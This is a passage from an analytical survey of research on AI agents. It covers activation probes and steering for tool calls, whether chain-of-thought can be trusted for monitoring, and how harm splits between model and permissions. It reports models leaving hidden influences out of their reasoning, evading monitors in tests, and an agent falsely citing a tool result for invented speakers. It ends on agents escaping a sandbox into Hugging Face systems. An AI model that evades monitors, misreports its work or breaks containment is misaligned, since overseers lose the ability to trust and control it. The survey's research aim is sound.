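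Next they applied the probes, without retraining, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), another benchmark of tool use. The tool-need probe agreed with the correct answer at 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. These figures are weak evidence that the probe works on new data, because most steps needed a tool. Gemma called a tool at nearly every step, including 98.5% of the steps that didn't need one, and was still right 87.6% of the time, so about 88% of the steps must have needed one. A monitor that always answered "tool needed" would therefore have matched the GPT-OSS probe and beaten the Gemma probe. The risk probe erred more clearly in one stock-trading run, where it rated all five steps high-risk although two of them only looked up information.

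The sparse autoencoders also made the monitor less accurate on held-out data. Probes on the raw activations identified the need for a tool at 81.8% of steps with GPT-OSS and 81.0% with Gemma, about 6 and 10 percentage points more than probes on the autoencoder features. On BFCL, raw activations did better for Gemma but worse for GPT-OSS. Tatsat and Shater prefer the autoencoders anyway because an auditor can inspect the features behind a warning. Some of the risk features are informative, such as those for passwords and logins. But the strongest features for tool need in GPT-OSS have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", so an auditor checking why the monitor flagged a step might learn only that the context contained numbers.

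To see which features matter, Tatsat and Shater set the highest-ranked ones to zero and reran the probe on ten steps per model. Removing ten features changed the probe's answer at four of the ten steps for GPT-OSS. For Gemma, removing 200 features changed one answer. This experiment tests the monitor rather than the cause of the agent's decision, because the models never produced new output from the altered features. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this and leave the causal test for later work.

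### Changing which tool the model calls

Other researchers did change the activations and watch what the model wrote. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, run a model on two or three example requests for each tool and average its activations at the last token of the prompt. The average is the tool's vector. To push the model from tool a to tool b, they add the difference between the two vectors to the activation h for a new request:

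h ← h + α (v_b − v_a)

where α sets the strength of the push. Interventions of this kind are called steering.

They gave eight models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, a list of 15 invented tools and tried to steer each model from every tool to every other one. Steering at the last layer produced a call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of these 210 pairs, depending on the model. Without steering, the models named the target tool in at most 1% of pairs, and steering with random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three pairs.

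Steering at the last layer could work just by raising the score of the tool's name, which would reveal little about how the model chooses. Wu and colleagues therefore compared their vectors, in three of the models, with a direction that only raises that score. Their vectors switched more calls than this direction did in the middle layers. At the layers where that advantage was largest, the vectors kept 92% to 100% of their effect after the researchers removed the part that raises the name's score. The model therefore makes some of the choice between tools before it begins to score words.

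The method is weakest where tools are similar. It never switched a call between send_email and send_message, whose vectors are nearly parallel. On real APIs from the ToolBench benchmark, it produced a call to the chosen API in only 23% to 37% of pairs. If a shop's agent confuses refund_item with refund_order, its developers would also be working with two similar tools.

The same vectors can give a warning before a wrong call. If a request's activation is about equally close to two tool vectors, the model is more likely to choose the wrong tool. Wu and colleagues measure the quality of the warning by its AUC (short for "area under the curve"). Suppose someone picks one wrong call and one correct call at random. The AUC is the probability that the wrong call has the higher warning score:

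AUC = P(score of a wrong call > score of a correct call)

with ties counted as half. For example, let two wrong calls have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct calls have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong call has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC describes only the ranking, so it doesn't say how many false alarms a particular threshold would cause.

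On BFCL, the warning had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.78 across four models. The model's confidence in the first token of the tool's name did worse, at 0.56 to 0.61. But Wu and colleagues also tested a score that compares the output probabilities of the tools' full names, and it did about as well as their warning. This score takes longer to compute but doesn't require reading any hidden layer. These figures are all uncertain because each model made only 13 to 61 errors.

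Unlike Tatsat and Shater, Wu and colleagues also compared the activations with text. They gave only the user's request to a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector. The encoder identified the required tool about as well as the larger model's activations did, so in these tests the information that the activations contained about the right tool was also available from the request. On a set of ten similar tools, the encoder was right 75% of the time, while the activations were right 43% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

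Their one test in a running agent was discouraging. They replaced the model's choice of tool with the one the vectors indicated on twenty simulated airline-service tasks. Across five models, the effect on the success rate ranged from a drop of 30 percentage points to a gain of 5.

### Changing whether the model calls a tool

A skipped order lookup results from an earlier decision about whether to call any tool at all. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision in Qwen3-8B, an open model that begins every tool call with a special marker, so the first token of its output shows whether it is calling a tool. The researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which changing the verb changed whether the model called a tool.

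They then copied activations from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt. Copying the layer 24 activation at the prompt's last position restored the tool call in every held-out pair. Their tool-call vector is the average difference in that activation between the two kinds of prompt. Adding it to the "discuss" prompts always produced a call, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts always prevented one.

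These prompts are short, and the researchers selected them because the verb mattered. They ran a harder test on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated telecom support conversations, where contexts had about 5,000 to 16,000 tokens and the model could choose from 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the same vector stopped 36.7% of the tool calls, and adding it produced a call at 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively. The researchers then repeated the work with six more models. The average of the two rates ranged from 48% to 85% across all seven models.

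The vector controls whether the model begins a tool call. Gong and colleagues don't check whether the model then selects a suitable tool or gives it the right arguments. Adding the vector to the shop's agent might make it look up an order instead of guessing the delivery date, or it might make the agent issue a refund by mistake.

They also investigated why the model calls tools so readily. Given its full instructions and a neutrally worded coding request, the model started a tool call with an average probability of 0.85. When the researchers deleted the template that shows the model how to format a tool call, the probability fell almost to zero. When they kept the template but removed the tool definitions and other instructions, it rose almost to 1, even for requests to discuss the code. The text that the harness adds therefore creates most of the tendency to call a tool. A builder could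 discover this by editing the prompt and rerunning the model, without reading any activations.

Inside the model, verbs such as "discuss" activate features that make it less likely to call a tool. When the researchers removed the contributions of just five such features, the model called a tool for 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts. They would not have found these features by editing the prompt.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite error, in which a model calls a tool without good reason. For example, a user asks for a song on Spotify without naming the song or the device, and the model calls the tool instead of asking for those details. Shi and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on the When2Call benchmark. The models called a tool in 92% to 99% of the cases that needed one, but were right in only 2% to 42% of the cases that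 didn't.

Shi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each model and selected two groups of features, one more active before tool calls and one more active before requests for information. Let m be the average activation of the first group minus that of the second. They fit

P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

where σ is the function that linear probes use to turn a number into a probability. If only the balance between the two groups mattered, β₀ would be zero and the model would call a tool half the time at m = 0. For Qwen3.5-4B, β is about 4.0 and β₀ about 2.1, so the probability of a call at m = 0 is 89%. It falls to 50% only at m = −0.53. The other five models showed an offset in the same direction, and Shi and colleagues conclude that a preference for calling tools is built into how the models decide.

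The fitted offset can't establish that by itself, because β₀ also absorbs the effect of every feature outside the two selected groups. Shi and colleagues retrained the autoencoders with different settings and found the same pattern in 34 of 36 cases, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one autoencoder. An omitted feature that all the settings share could still explain it.

They also corrected the offset by steering the activations enough to shift m by −β₀/β. For comparison, they left the activations unchanged and added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to ask when a request lacks details. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for three of the six models.

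| Model | Change | Tool needed | No tool needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 96.5% | 37.6% | 69.9% |
| | Steering | 91.7% | 54.6% | 75.0% |
| | Added sentence | 67.7% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | None | 92.0% | 41.7% | 69.3% |
| | Steering | 89.9% | 45.8% | 70.1% |
| | Added sentence | 35.9% | 87.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 98.6% | 2.3% | 55.2% |
| | Steering | 89.8% | 9.4% | 53.6% |
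| | Added sentence | 94.7% | 15.9% | 59.2% |

On the Qwen and Ministral models, the added sentence stopped many calls that the task needed, and steering stopped fewer. This is a practical advantage of working inside the model, though Shi and colleagues tried only one sentence, and a better one might have stopped fewer needed calls. Steering made the overall result worse on Gemma 3 1B and changed almost nothing on the larger Gemma model. Each test covered a single decision, so the results don't show what steering would do over a long run.

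### Reading the links between tool calls

In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. They used a probe on the model's activations to predict, for each pair of tool calls in a run, whether the earlier call's output supplied an argument of the later one. For instance, two calls are linked if get_user returns an ID that get_order then uses.

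The probe reached an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.792 for predictions from the order of the calls alone and 0.830 for predictions from the order, the tools' names and overlapping text. The activations therefore add some information to these simple clues. But Sun and Kazakov got the labels for training and testing from the log, by searching each call's arguments for text from earlier outputs. A developer who has the log can run the same search and doesn't need a probe.

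Sun and Kazakov also replaced the activations at an earlier call with those from another run. This changed what the probe read later, but the agent still made the same tool call. They therefore limit their claims to what the model represents and don't say that this representation controls the agent.

### A web agent that invents page elements

Aghzal and colleagues used most of these methods together to try to explain one failure. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites, for up to ten actions per task, and gave it a list of the available actions on each page. Of the 2,071 actions the model produced, 32.6% were not on the list. In one task, it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked "Shop".

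Many of the invented elements had plausible names such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find". Aghzal and colleagues applied the model's final scoring step to its later layers and found that these general words already had the highest scores there. When the model was about to produce a valid action, words from the actual page scored highest instead. The researchers infer that the model often commits to a strategy that doesn't fit the page.

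The researchers first looked for the components responsible for the invented actions. They changed one component at a time, either multiplying a feed-forward step's output by ten or adding noise to an attention head. Some of these changes made valid actions invalid, but they produced broken strings such as "VAR-1000000000" rather than the well-formed names the model normally invents. The researchers then changed several components together. The best combination strengthened all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented actions would fall only from 32.6% to 31.3%.

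The researchers also tested which part of the context was responsible. Corrupting the model's representation of the action list lowered the average probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 when they corrupted the task description. Restoring the original activations at layer 27 recovered 0.36. The list influences the decision, but the result doesn't show which of its entries or properties leads the model to invent an element.

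One possible cause is that the list lacks the option the model would otherwise choose. To create matched examples, the researchers took steps where the model had chosen a valid action, deleted that option from the list and reran the step. The model invented an element in 38% of cases and picked another valid action in the rest. The altered runs reached different pages after a single step, so the researchers couldn't compare them with the originals beyond that point.

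A linear probe predicted the failure much better than these experiments explained it. The researchers trained the probe on 1,433 actions and tested it on 356 actions from other runs. It reached an AUC of 0.80 at layer 18 on the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any output.

A monitor with an AUC of 0.80 could still raise many false alarms. If the scores for invented and valid actions followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the invented actions would also flag about 36% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 actions, 326 of them invented, the monitor would raise about 261 correct alarms and 245 false ones. That many false alarms might be acceptable if each alarm only made the model try again, but not if each one called in a person.

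The researchers then steered the model along the probe's direction. Steering worked best at layer 17, at the point where the model starts to specify the page element. There it corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. Over all the actions, those rates would reduce the share of invented actions from 32.6% to about 10%. An action counts as corrected if it appears on the list, so it could still be the wrong link for the task.

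Both the probe and the steering depended on how the harness formatted the list of available actions. When the researchers replaced its JSON format (a common notation for structured data) with a numbered Markdown list of the same actions, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. A builder who reformatted the prompt could therefore weaken the monitor without noticing.

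The sparse autoencoder gave Aghzal and colleagues nothing useful, because the features that differed most between invented and valid actions promoted words unrelated to the failure. They attribute this to the autoencoder's training on ordinary text. Shi and colleagues' work partly supports this explanation, since they continued training their autoencoders on tool-use examples and found features that predicted the model's decisions well. But they studied a simpler decision, so the training data may not fully explain the difference.

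In a deployed agent, the harness can catch invented actions much more simply. It made the list of available actions, so it can check whether each action is on the list before carrying it out. This check would catch every failure in the study, where a failure means choosing an action that isn't on the list. The harness could then ask the model to choose again. Reading the activations gives an earlier warning and some evidence about the cause, but the record also shows these failures.

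### Two kinds of failure and three assumptions

In the earlier version of the study, Aghzal and colleagues distinguish surface-level failures from trajectory-level failures. A surface-level failure is a visible error in the output that arises within one forward pass, such as a misspelled order number or a tool call with a missing bracket. In a trajectory-level failure, each output may be well formed, but the agent chooses the wrong actions. It might keep searching for a refund policy after three searches have shown that the shop doesn't have one, or slowly drift from the customer's request.

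They argue that mechanistic methods suit surface-level failures and struggle with trajectory-level ones, because the methods rely on three assumptions that agents break.

The web-agent study provides direct evidence against the assumption of a local cause, which is that a few components or positions in the text account for the behaviour. No small group of components corrected even a tenth of the invented actions. Similarly, Gong and colleagues could change the model's decision at one position in one layer, but their searches for a circuit showed that reproducing the behaviour accurately required computation spread across the model.

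Activation patching assumes a stable baseline, meaning that researchers can find well-matched pairs, which two steps of an agent rarely provide. This is a serious problem for comparing whole runs, but less so for a single recorded step, because a developer can feed the saved context to the model again and change one thing. Gong and colleagues also got around the problem by finding their vector with matched prompts and then using it in long conversations that had no matched partner. It still worked there, though less reliably.

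The closed-system assumption is that everything needed to explain the outcome is inside the model. For agents, this assumption fails whenever a website or database they use changes, as in the earlier example of the updated site. Aghzal and colleagues don't need an experiment to establish this, and a better mechanistic method wouldn't make the assumption true.

Aghzal and colleagues classify the invented page elements as a trajectory-level failure because the model seems to settle on a strategy before it takes account of the page. The label fits poorly, since the error is visible in a single action, the probe detects it within a single step, and steering at one position usually corrects it. The early warning shows that the decision forms before the model writes the action, but not that it formed at an earlier step of the run. Aghzal and colleagues say that earlier steps may have influenced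 it, but their probes don't track how a plan develops across steps. The study therefore supports their claim about local causes much better than their claim about failures that build up over time.

### How much one small model can show

The study covers one model with seven billion parameters, one type of failure and one set of websites. Aghzal and colleagues point to earlier work in which much stronger models also invented page elements when they could only click, scroll, type and hover. The failure is therefore not unique to this model, but other models might produce it through a different computation, which could be easier or harder to find.

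Results in the tool-calling studies differed widely between models. Ten features had a large effect on Tatsat and Shater's probe for GPT-OSS, but 200 features had little effect on their probe for Gemma. Shi and colleagues' correction helped the Qwen and Ministral models but failed on Gemma. The studies used different features and tasks, but they give good reason not to generalise from one model, whether the result is positive or negative.

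Aghzal and colleagues also argue that robots, coding agents and agents that call tools raise the same difficulties. They base this on other researchers' descriptions of how such agents fail, and did not repeat their own experiments on these agents. Testing one model is enough to show that standard methods can fail on a realistic agent, but showing that they usually fail would require tests on several models and several kinds of failure, with the true cause known in advance. Aghzal and colleagues report that no such benchmark exists.

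Steering along one direction at one layer corrects 85% of the errors, but they argue that this doesn't show the cause is local. In their view, steering confirms that the activations at that position influence the outcome, but doesn't show which components or parts of the context produced those activations.

A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose twenty components each add 0.1 to the score of "Search", for a total of 2.0, while the correct link has a score of 1.5. Removing any one component leaves "Search" with 1.9, so the model still chooses it. Steering that subtracts 1 from the total makes the model choose the correct link whichever components produced the total, so it can correct an error even when the cause is unknown.

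The steering result does count against a stronger version of their claim. An agent's decision may come from many components, but steering along a single direction at some point in the model can be enough to change it. A developer may not need to know more than that to prevent the failure, but would need to know more to predict whether the correction will still work with a new prompt format, as the failure with the numbered list showed.

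### Which failures the internals have exposed

Researchers have used activations to predict four kinds of mistake that agents make: missed tool calls, unnecessary calls, calls to the wrong tool and invented page elements. For each kind, they have also found directions in some models that change the relevant decision. A warning before the mistake happens is useful when the action is a payment.

None of these studies uncovered a failure that was invisible in the text. The researchers needed examples of right and wrong decisions before they could train a probe or choose features, and they took these from correct answers in a dataset, the model's output or a list of permitted actions. Their probes can recognise known failures earlier, but the studies don't show that the probes would detect a failure nobody had thought to label. Gurnee and colleagues' blackmail experiment is still better evidence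 for hidden causes, though even there the model's written reasoning usually mentioned that the scenario might be a test.

Before the model starts writing, its activations depend only on the weights and the context, so a probe can't add any information specific to that step that a complete record lacks. A developer who can't read the weights can rerun the same model on the saved context 20 times and count how often it skips the lookup. If it does so in 14 runs, the developer learns that the context makes this failure likely. A probe could give a similar warning from a single pass, in time to stop the action. Explaining the failure would also require finding out how the model turns that context into the decision, which researchers have done only in part for realistic agents.

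The studies help even less with failures that develop over many steps. None used activations to find the step at which an agent abandoned its goal, or to explain why it kept to a plan despite new evidence against it. Sun and Kazakov come closest by reading the links between calls, but changing that representation didn't change what the agent did.

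## Can the model's written reasoning replace a look inside?

An agent's model often writes out its reasoning before the agent acts. Suppose the shop's agent gives a delivery date without calling get_order, and its reasoning includes the sentence "The confirmation email already has a date, so no lookup is needed." If the harness stored that text, a developer can find the sentence with an ordinary search, without the weights or any labelled examples. The sentence seems to explain in plain English why the agent skipped the lookup.

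Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as a way to interpret the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought did so. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

But the sentence about the email is model output, just like the reply to the customer. The email may have led the model to skip the lookup, or the model may have written down a plausible reason after something else led it to skip. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call written reasoning faithful if its content reflects the computation that produces the output. They call a behaviour monitorable if a reader, human or machine, can detect it from the reasoning or output more accurately than a simple baseline. A monitor that looks for skipped lookups could use the sentence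 to flag this run even if the email did not affect the decision.

### What a developer gets to read

The reasoning a model writes before an action becomes part of its input, so it can affect that action. Some providers return this raw text, and *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral among them. Others return a summary or nothing. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares vendors' documentation as of May 2026, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models expose only summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens. Anthropic offers several display settings, and its Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning by default.

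Li and colleagues point out that a summary can drop hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the raw text contained "the date in the email may have changed" and the summary had only "Used the date from the email", the developer would lose the best clue to the failure. Li and colleagues don't test how often this happens. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which both summaries and fuller reasoning helped readers predict whether an answer was correct. How much they helped depended on how capable the reader was and whether it had the prompt.

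An explanation requested afterwards is further from the decision, because the model produces it in new forward passes, in reply to a question such as "Why did you skip the lookup?" The reply can draw on the conversation so far, but it need not match the computation that led the model to skip the lookup, and a false reason can continue the conversation as naturally as the true one.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

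Researchers often test faithfulness by introducing a known influence on a model's answer and checking whether its reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint, such as an expert's opinion or metadata containing an answer. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

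Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted it as influential if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint. This happened 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 35.5% when the hint claimed that the model had given the same answer before, and 79.4% when the answer was presented as taken from a database without authorisation.

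These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version and 39% in the earlier one, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the gap. Young's two ways of judging the reasoning also disagreed, with scores of 68.3% and 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B. Some answers may also have changed for reasons other than the hint, because Young compared only one answer without the hint to one with it. In those cases, the hint would have had no influence for the reasoning to report.

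*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that leaving out a hint doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning unfaithful. A model's computation may not translate neatly into a list of steps, so any readable account of it will omit something. This is a fair defence of the reasoning the model does write down, but a developer still can't conclude that a particular passage had no influence on the agent just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

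Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hints. On average, the words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though the task of picking one of four options gives little reason to list influences in the answer. Either way, a developer who logs only the final answers loses most of these acknowledgements.

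### When the model has to write out its working

A model can use a simple hint within a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that harmful plans are often too complicated to work out in one pass. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, it tested three models on mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, and gave them clues to the answers. Some clues were simple, while others needed several steps, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. If a model then solved the problem, it had almost certainly used the clue.

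METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't work out without written reasoning. Only three runs had reasoning that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out. This test is looser than requiring the model to acknowledge the clue, because a model that does the right calculation but attributes it to a dream still passes.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning and classify whether the model had used a clue or solved the problem itself. It was correct on 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without one. It also caught about 99% of the runs with clues that never required written working, so reasoning that was unfaithful by the stricter standard still revealed that the model had used a clue. Those rates would produce many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would catch about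 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others.

A later replication, Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), tested 11 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5. When given simple hints, models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that answer with no hint. With hints that required calculation, the increase was at most 5 points. Dhoot notes that some models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them. In another experiment, models that could have decoded a hint silently usually wrote out the working anyway. Dhoot warns that models could stop doing this if developers trained them against monitors.

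Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a limit to METR's argument. They gave models up to 31 billion parameters difficult classification tasks, including the diagnosis of thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. To measure a fact's influence, they removed it from the prompt and sampled the model's answers again. If p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, at least

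R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers depended on the fact, provided that p₁ is the larger. For example, if a model is right in 50% of runs when the prompt gives the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't, R is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%.

The researchers kept only cases in which Qwen3-8B had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without written reasoning. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the model's correct thyroid diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never used either fact.

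The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry influenced the model's answers mostly through its written reasoning, which changed when the fact was present but didn't mention it. To test whether the model instead took the fact into account only when answering, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, added the fact to the prompt, and had the model answer with the old reasoning held fixed. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect of the patient's sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine entry.

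The two results are compatible because METR's harder clues took several steps of reasoning to use, whereas a patient's sex can slightly influence many judgements about something else. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the behaviour itself requires many consecutive steps of reasoning, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, a shop could expect its refund agent to write down a plan for splitting a large refund into five small ones, but not to write that it is stricter with customers who make spelling mistakes.

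### Readers who miss the mistake

Even complete reasoning helps only if the reader can judge it. Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models check 59 analyses that an open model, DeepSeek-14B, had written about possible security flaws. The checkers had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a correct reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human label (correct, partially correct or incorrect) in 42% of cases, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have matched in 53%. Across analyses written by three models, the checkers recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones.

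In one case the checkers unanimously accepted a claim that null characters inside a string would make a program write past the end of its memory. The claim is wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. A second human expert, working from the same material as the checkers, agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the material was usable. The checkers included GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1, and stronger models may do better.

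This failure doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful. Li and colleagues removed a direction in the model's activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. That is modest evidence that the direction, which also tracks a step in the written reasoning, affects the answer. A monitor may therefore be unable to use written reasoning even when that reasoning has some connection to the model's computation.

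### Less to monitor in newer models

METR's argument depends on models needing to write down the reasoning that a monitor is meant to catch, and newer models may need to do so less often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main tests, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed a task without any instruction to hide its behaviour, and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done. The second model received Astra's reasoning alone, its actions and outputs alone, or all three.

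Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that had only the actions. But monitors limited to the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed with longer reasoning but persisted in two sets of tests. In those tests, a change the testers had made to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of the change.

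Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. This offers limited reassurance, because in one test both models secretly leaked confidential figures and Astra's method was easier to spot. Monitors that could see everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI also measured how well the models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. When told not to reason about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Greater control over this text makes it less reliable for monitoring.

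Astra can also complete many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. Customers can't switch the reasoning off, but the result shows that the model can do more of its work without leaving any reasoning to read. When testers asked Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes mainly from such adversarial tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. Still, OpenAI says that reading its models' raw reasoning, which it can do, is not enough for auditing them, and it is investigating monitors based on activations.

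### Asking the model to explain itself

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim and colleagues suggest a more active use of the model's ability to write, which they call "agentic interpretability". Over several turns, the model works out what the user knows and adapts its help so that the user understands the model better. Suppose the shop's developer asks about the skipped lookups. The model might infer from the conversation that the developer has never read the tool definitions, point out an ambiguous line in the description of get_order, and propose customer messages for testing it. The developer could then try to predict which messages would lead to a skipped lookup.

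That last step makes the dialogue useful as evidence, because the developer can check the predictions even if the model's account of itself is wrong. Kim and colleagues give hypothetical examples of their approach but no experiments. They also admit it would be hard to evaluate, since the user's replies are part of the method and two developers would have different conversations.

A model's explanation may be fluent but false. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit deceptive models, and that methods such as mechanistic interpretability may be better for high-stakes uses. They reply that a deceptive model would find it hard to avoid contradicting itself under long questioning. But a consistent story can still be false, and even a model that isn't deceptive can give a wrong account of its own computation. Their stronger suggestion is to alter the model's activations during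 the conversation and compare its explanations with the effects. This requires access to the model's internals, so it would supplement a look inside rather than replace one.

In *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026), an engineer at Sentry, which makes software-monitoring tools, describes a false explanation from an ordinary agent. The engineer had built an assistant to help people plan their visit to an AI conference, and asked it for some famous speakers. It replied that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage, and added a "Founder of Stability AI" who doesn't exist. When the engineer asked where Altman's name had come from, the agent said it had called a function named getTracks, which returned the speakers for each session.

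The trace confirmed that the agent had called getTracks, but the function had returned only a conference track's identifier, name, colour and description, with no speakers. A list of the tools used would have made the answer look well sourced. The engineer had to open the call and read the result to refute the agent's explanation.

The trace also showed part of the cause. A router had sent the question down a path whose only data tool had no information about speakers. The trace didn't show why the model then produced names instead of saying it had no list. Sentry suggests that models usually fill such gaps from their training data, and that cheaper models like this one follow instructions less reliably. That is plausible, but the trace doesn't show whether it is true. Something like the suppressed "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku might explain Altman's name, but it less easily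 explains the nonexistent founder. To find out, someone would have to examine or experiment on the model. The engineer instead fixed the routing, told the model never to name a speaker that a tool hadn't returned, and wrote a test to catch invented names.

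## Is the fault in the model or in its permissions?

When an agent does damage, people tend to blame either the model for trying or the system for letting it. Usually both had to happen. Suppose the shop's support agent refunds an order that nobody complained about. The model produced the call and the payment service accepted it. Without the call, or with a rule that blocked it, the shop would have kept its money, so each was a necessary cause of the loss. (The stale database row was an exception, because the agent attempted nothing improper.)

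### Attempts and open routes

The chance of harm in one conversation is

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(allowed given attempt)

where "allowed" means that nothing stopped the action, including permission rules, network limits and human reviewers. If the agent attempts a wrongful refund in 2% of conversations and the system lets half of those attempts through, the result is

2% × 50% = 1%

Training that halved the attempts would reduce this to 0.5%, and so would rules that blocked half of the refunds now getting through. The formula doesn't determine which factor is more to blame, just as Shapley values can't distinguish between components that are all indispensable. But it helps a developer work out which factor is easier to reduce.

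To estimate the two factors separately, the shop needs a log that includes refused calls. A log of only completed refunds would show wrongful ones in 1% of conversations, whether the model tries in 2% and half the attempts are refused, or tries in 1% and always succeeds.

The formula also hides the effect of persistence. Suppose there are five independent routes to a refund, and each is open with probability 0.1. The probability that at least one is open is

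1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 = 0.41

An agent that gives up after one refusal gets through 10% of the time, while one that tries all five routes gets through 41%. If 2% of conversations include an attempt, the chance of harm per conversation rises from 0.2% to about 0.8%, even though the shop hasn't changed any permissions.

Persistence comes from the model, yet here it raises the second factor. Standing instructions belong to the harness, but they may lower the number of attempts. The two factors therefore don't correspond neatly to the model and its permissions.

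The 0.41 depends on the routes being independent. If all five rely on the same password check, they are open or closed together, and an agent that tries every one still succeeds only 10% of the time. The number of agents also matters. If each of 100 agents independently has a 2% chance of making an attempt, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If the agents can share what they find, one agent's success may open the route for the rest.

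### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without access to the open internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents communicated with each other, reached the internet and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a small part.

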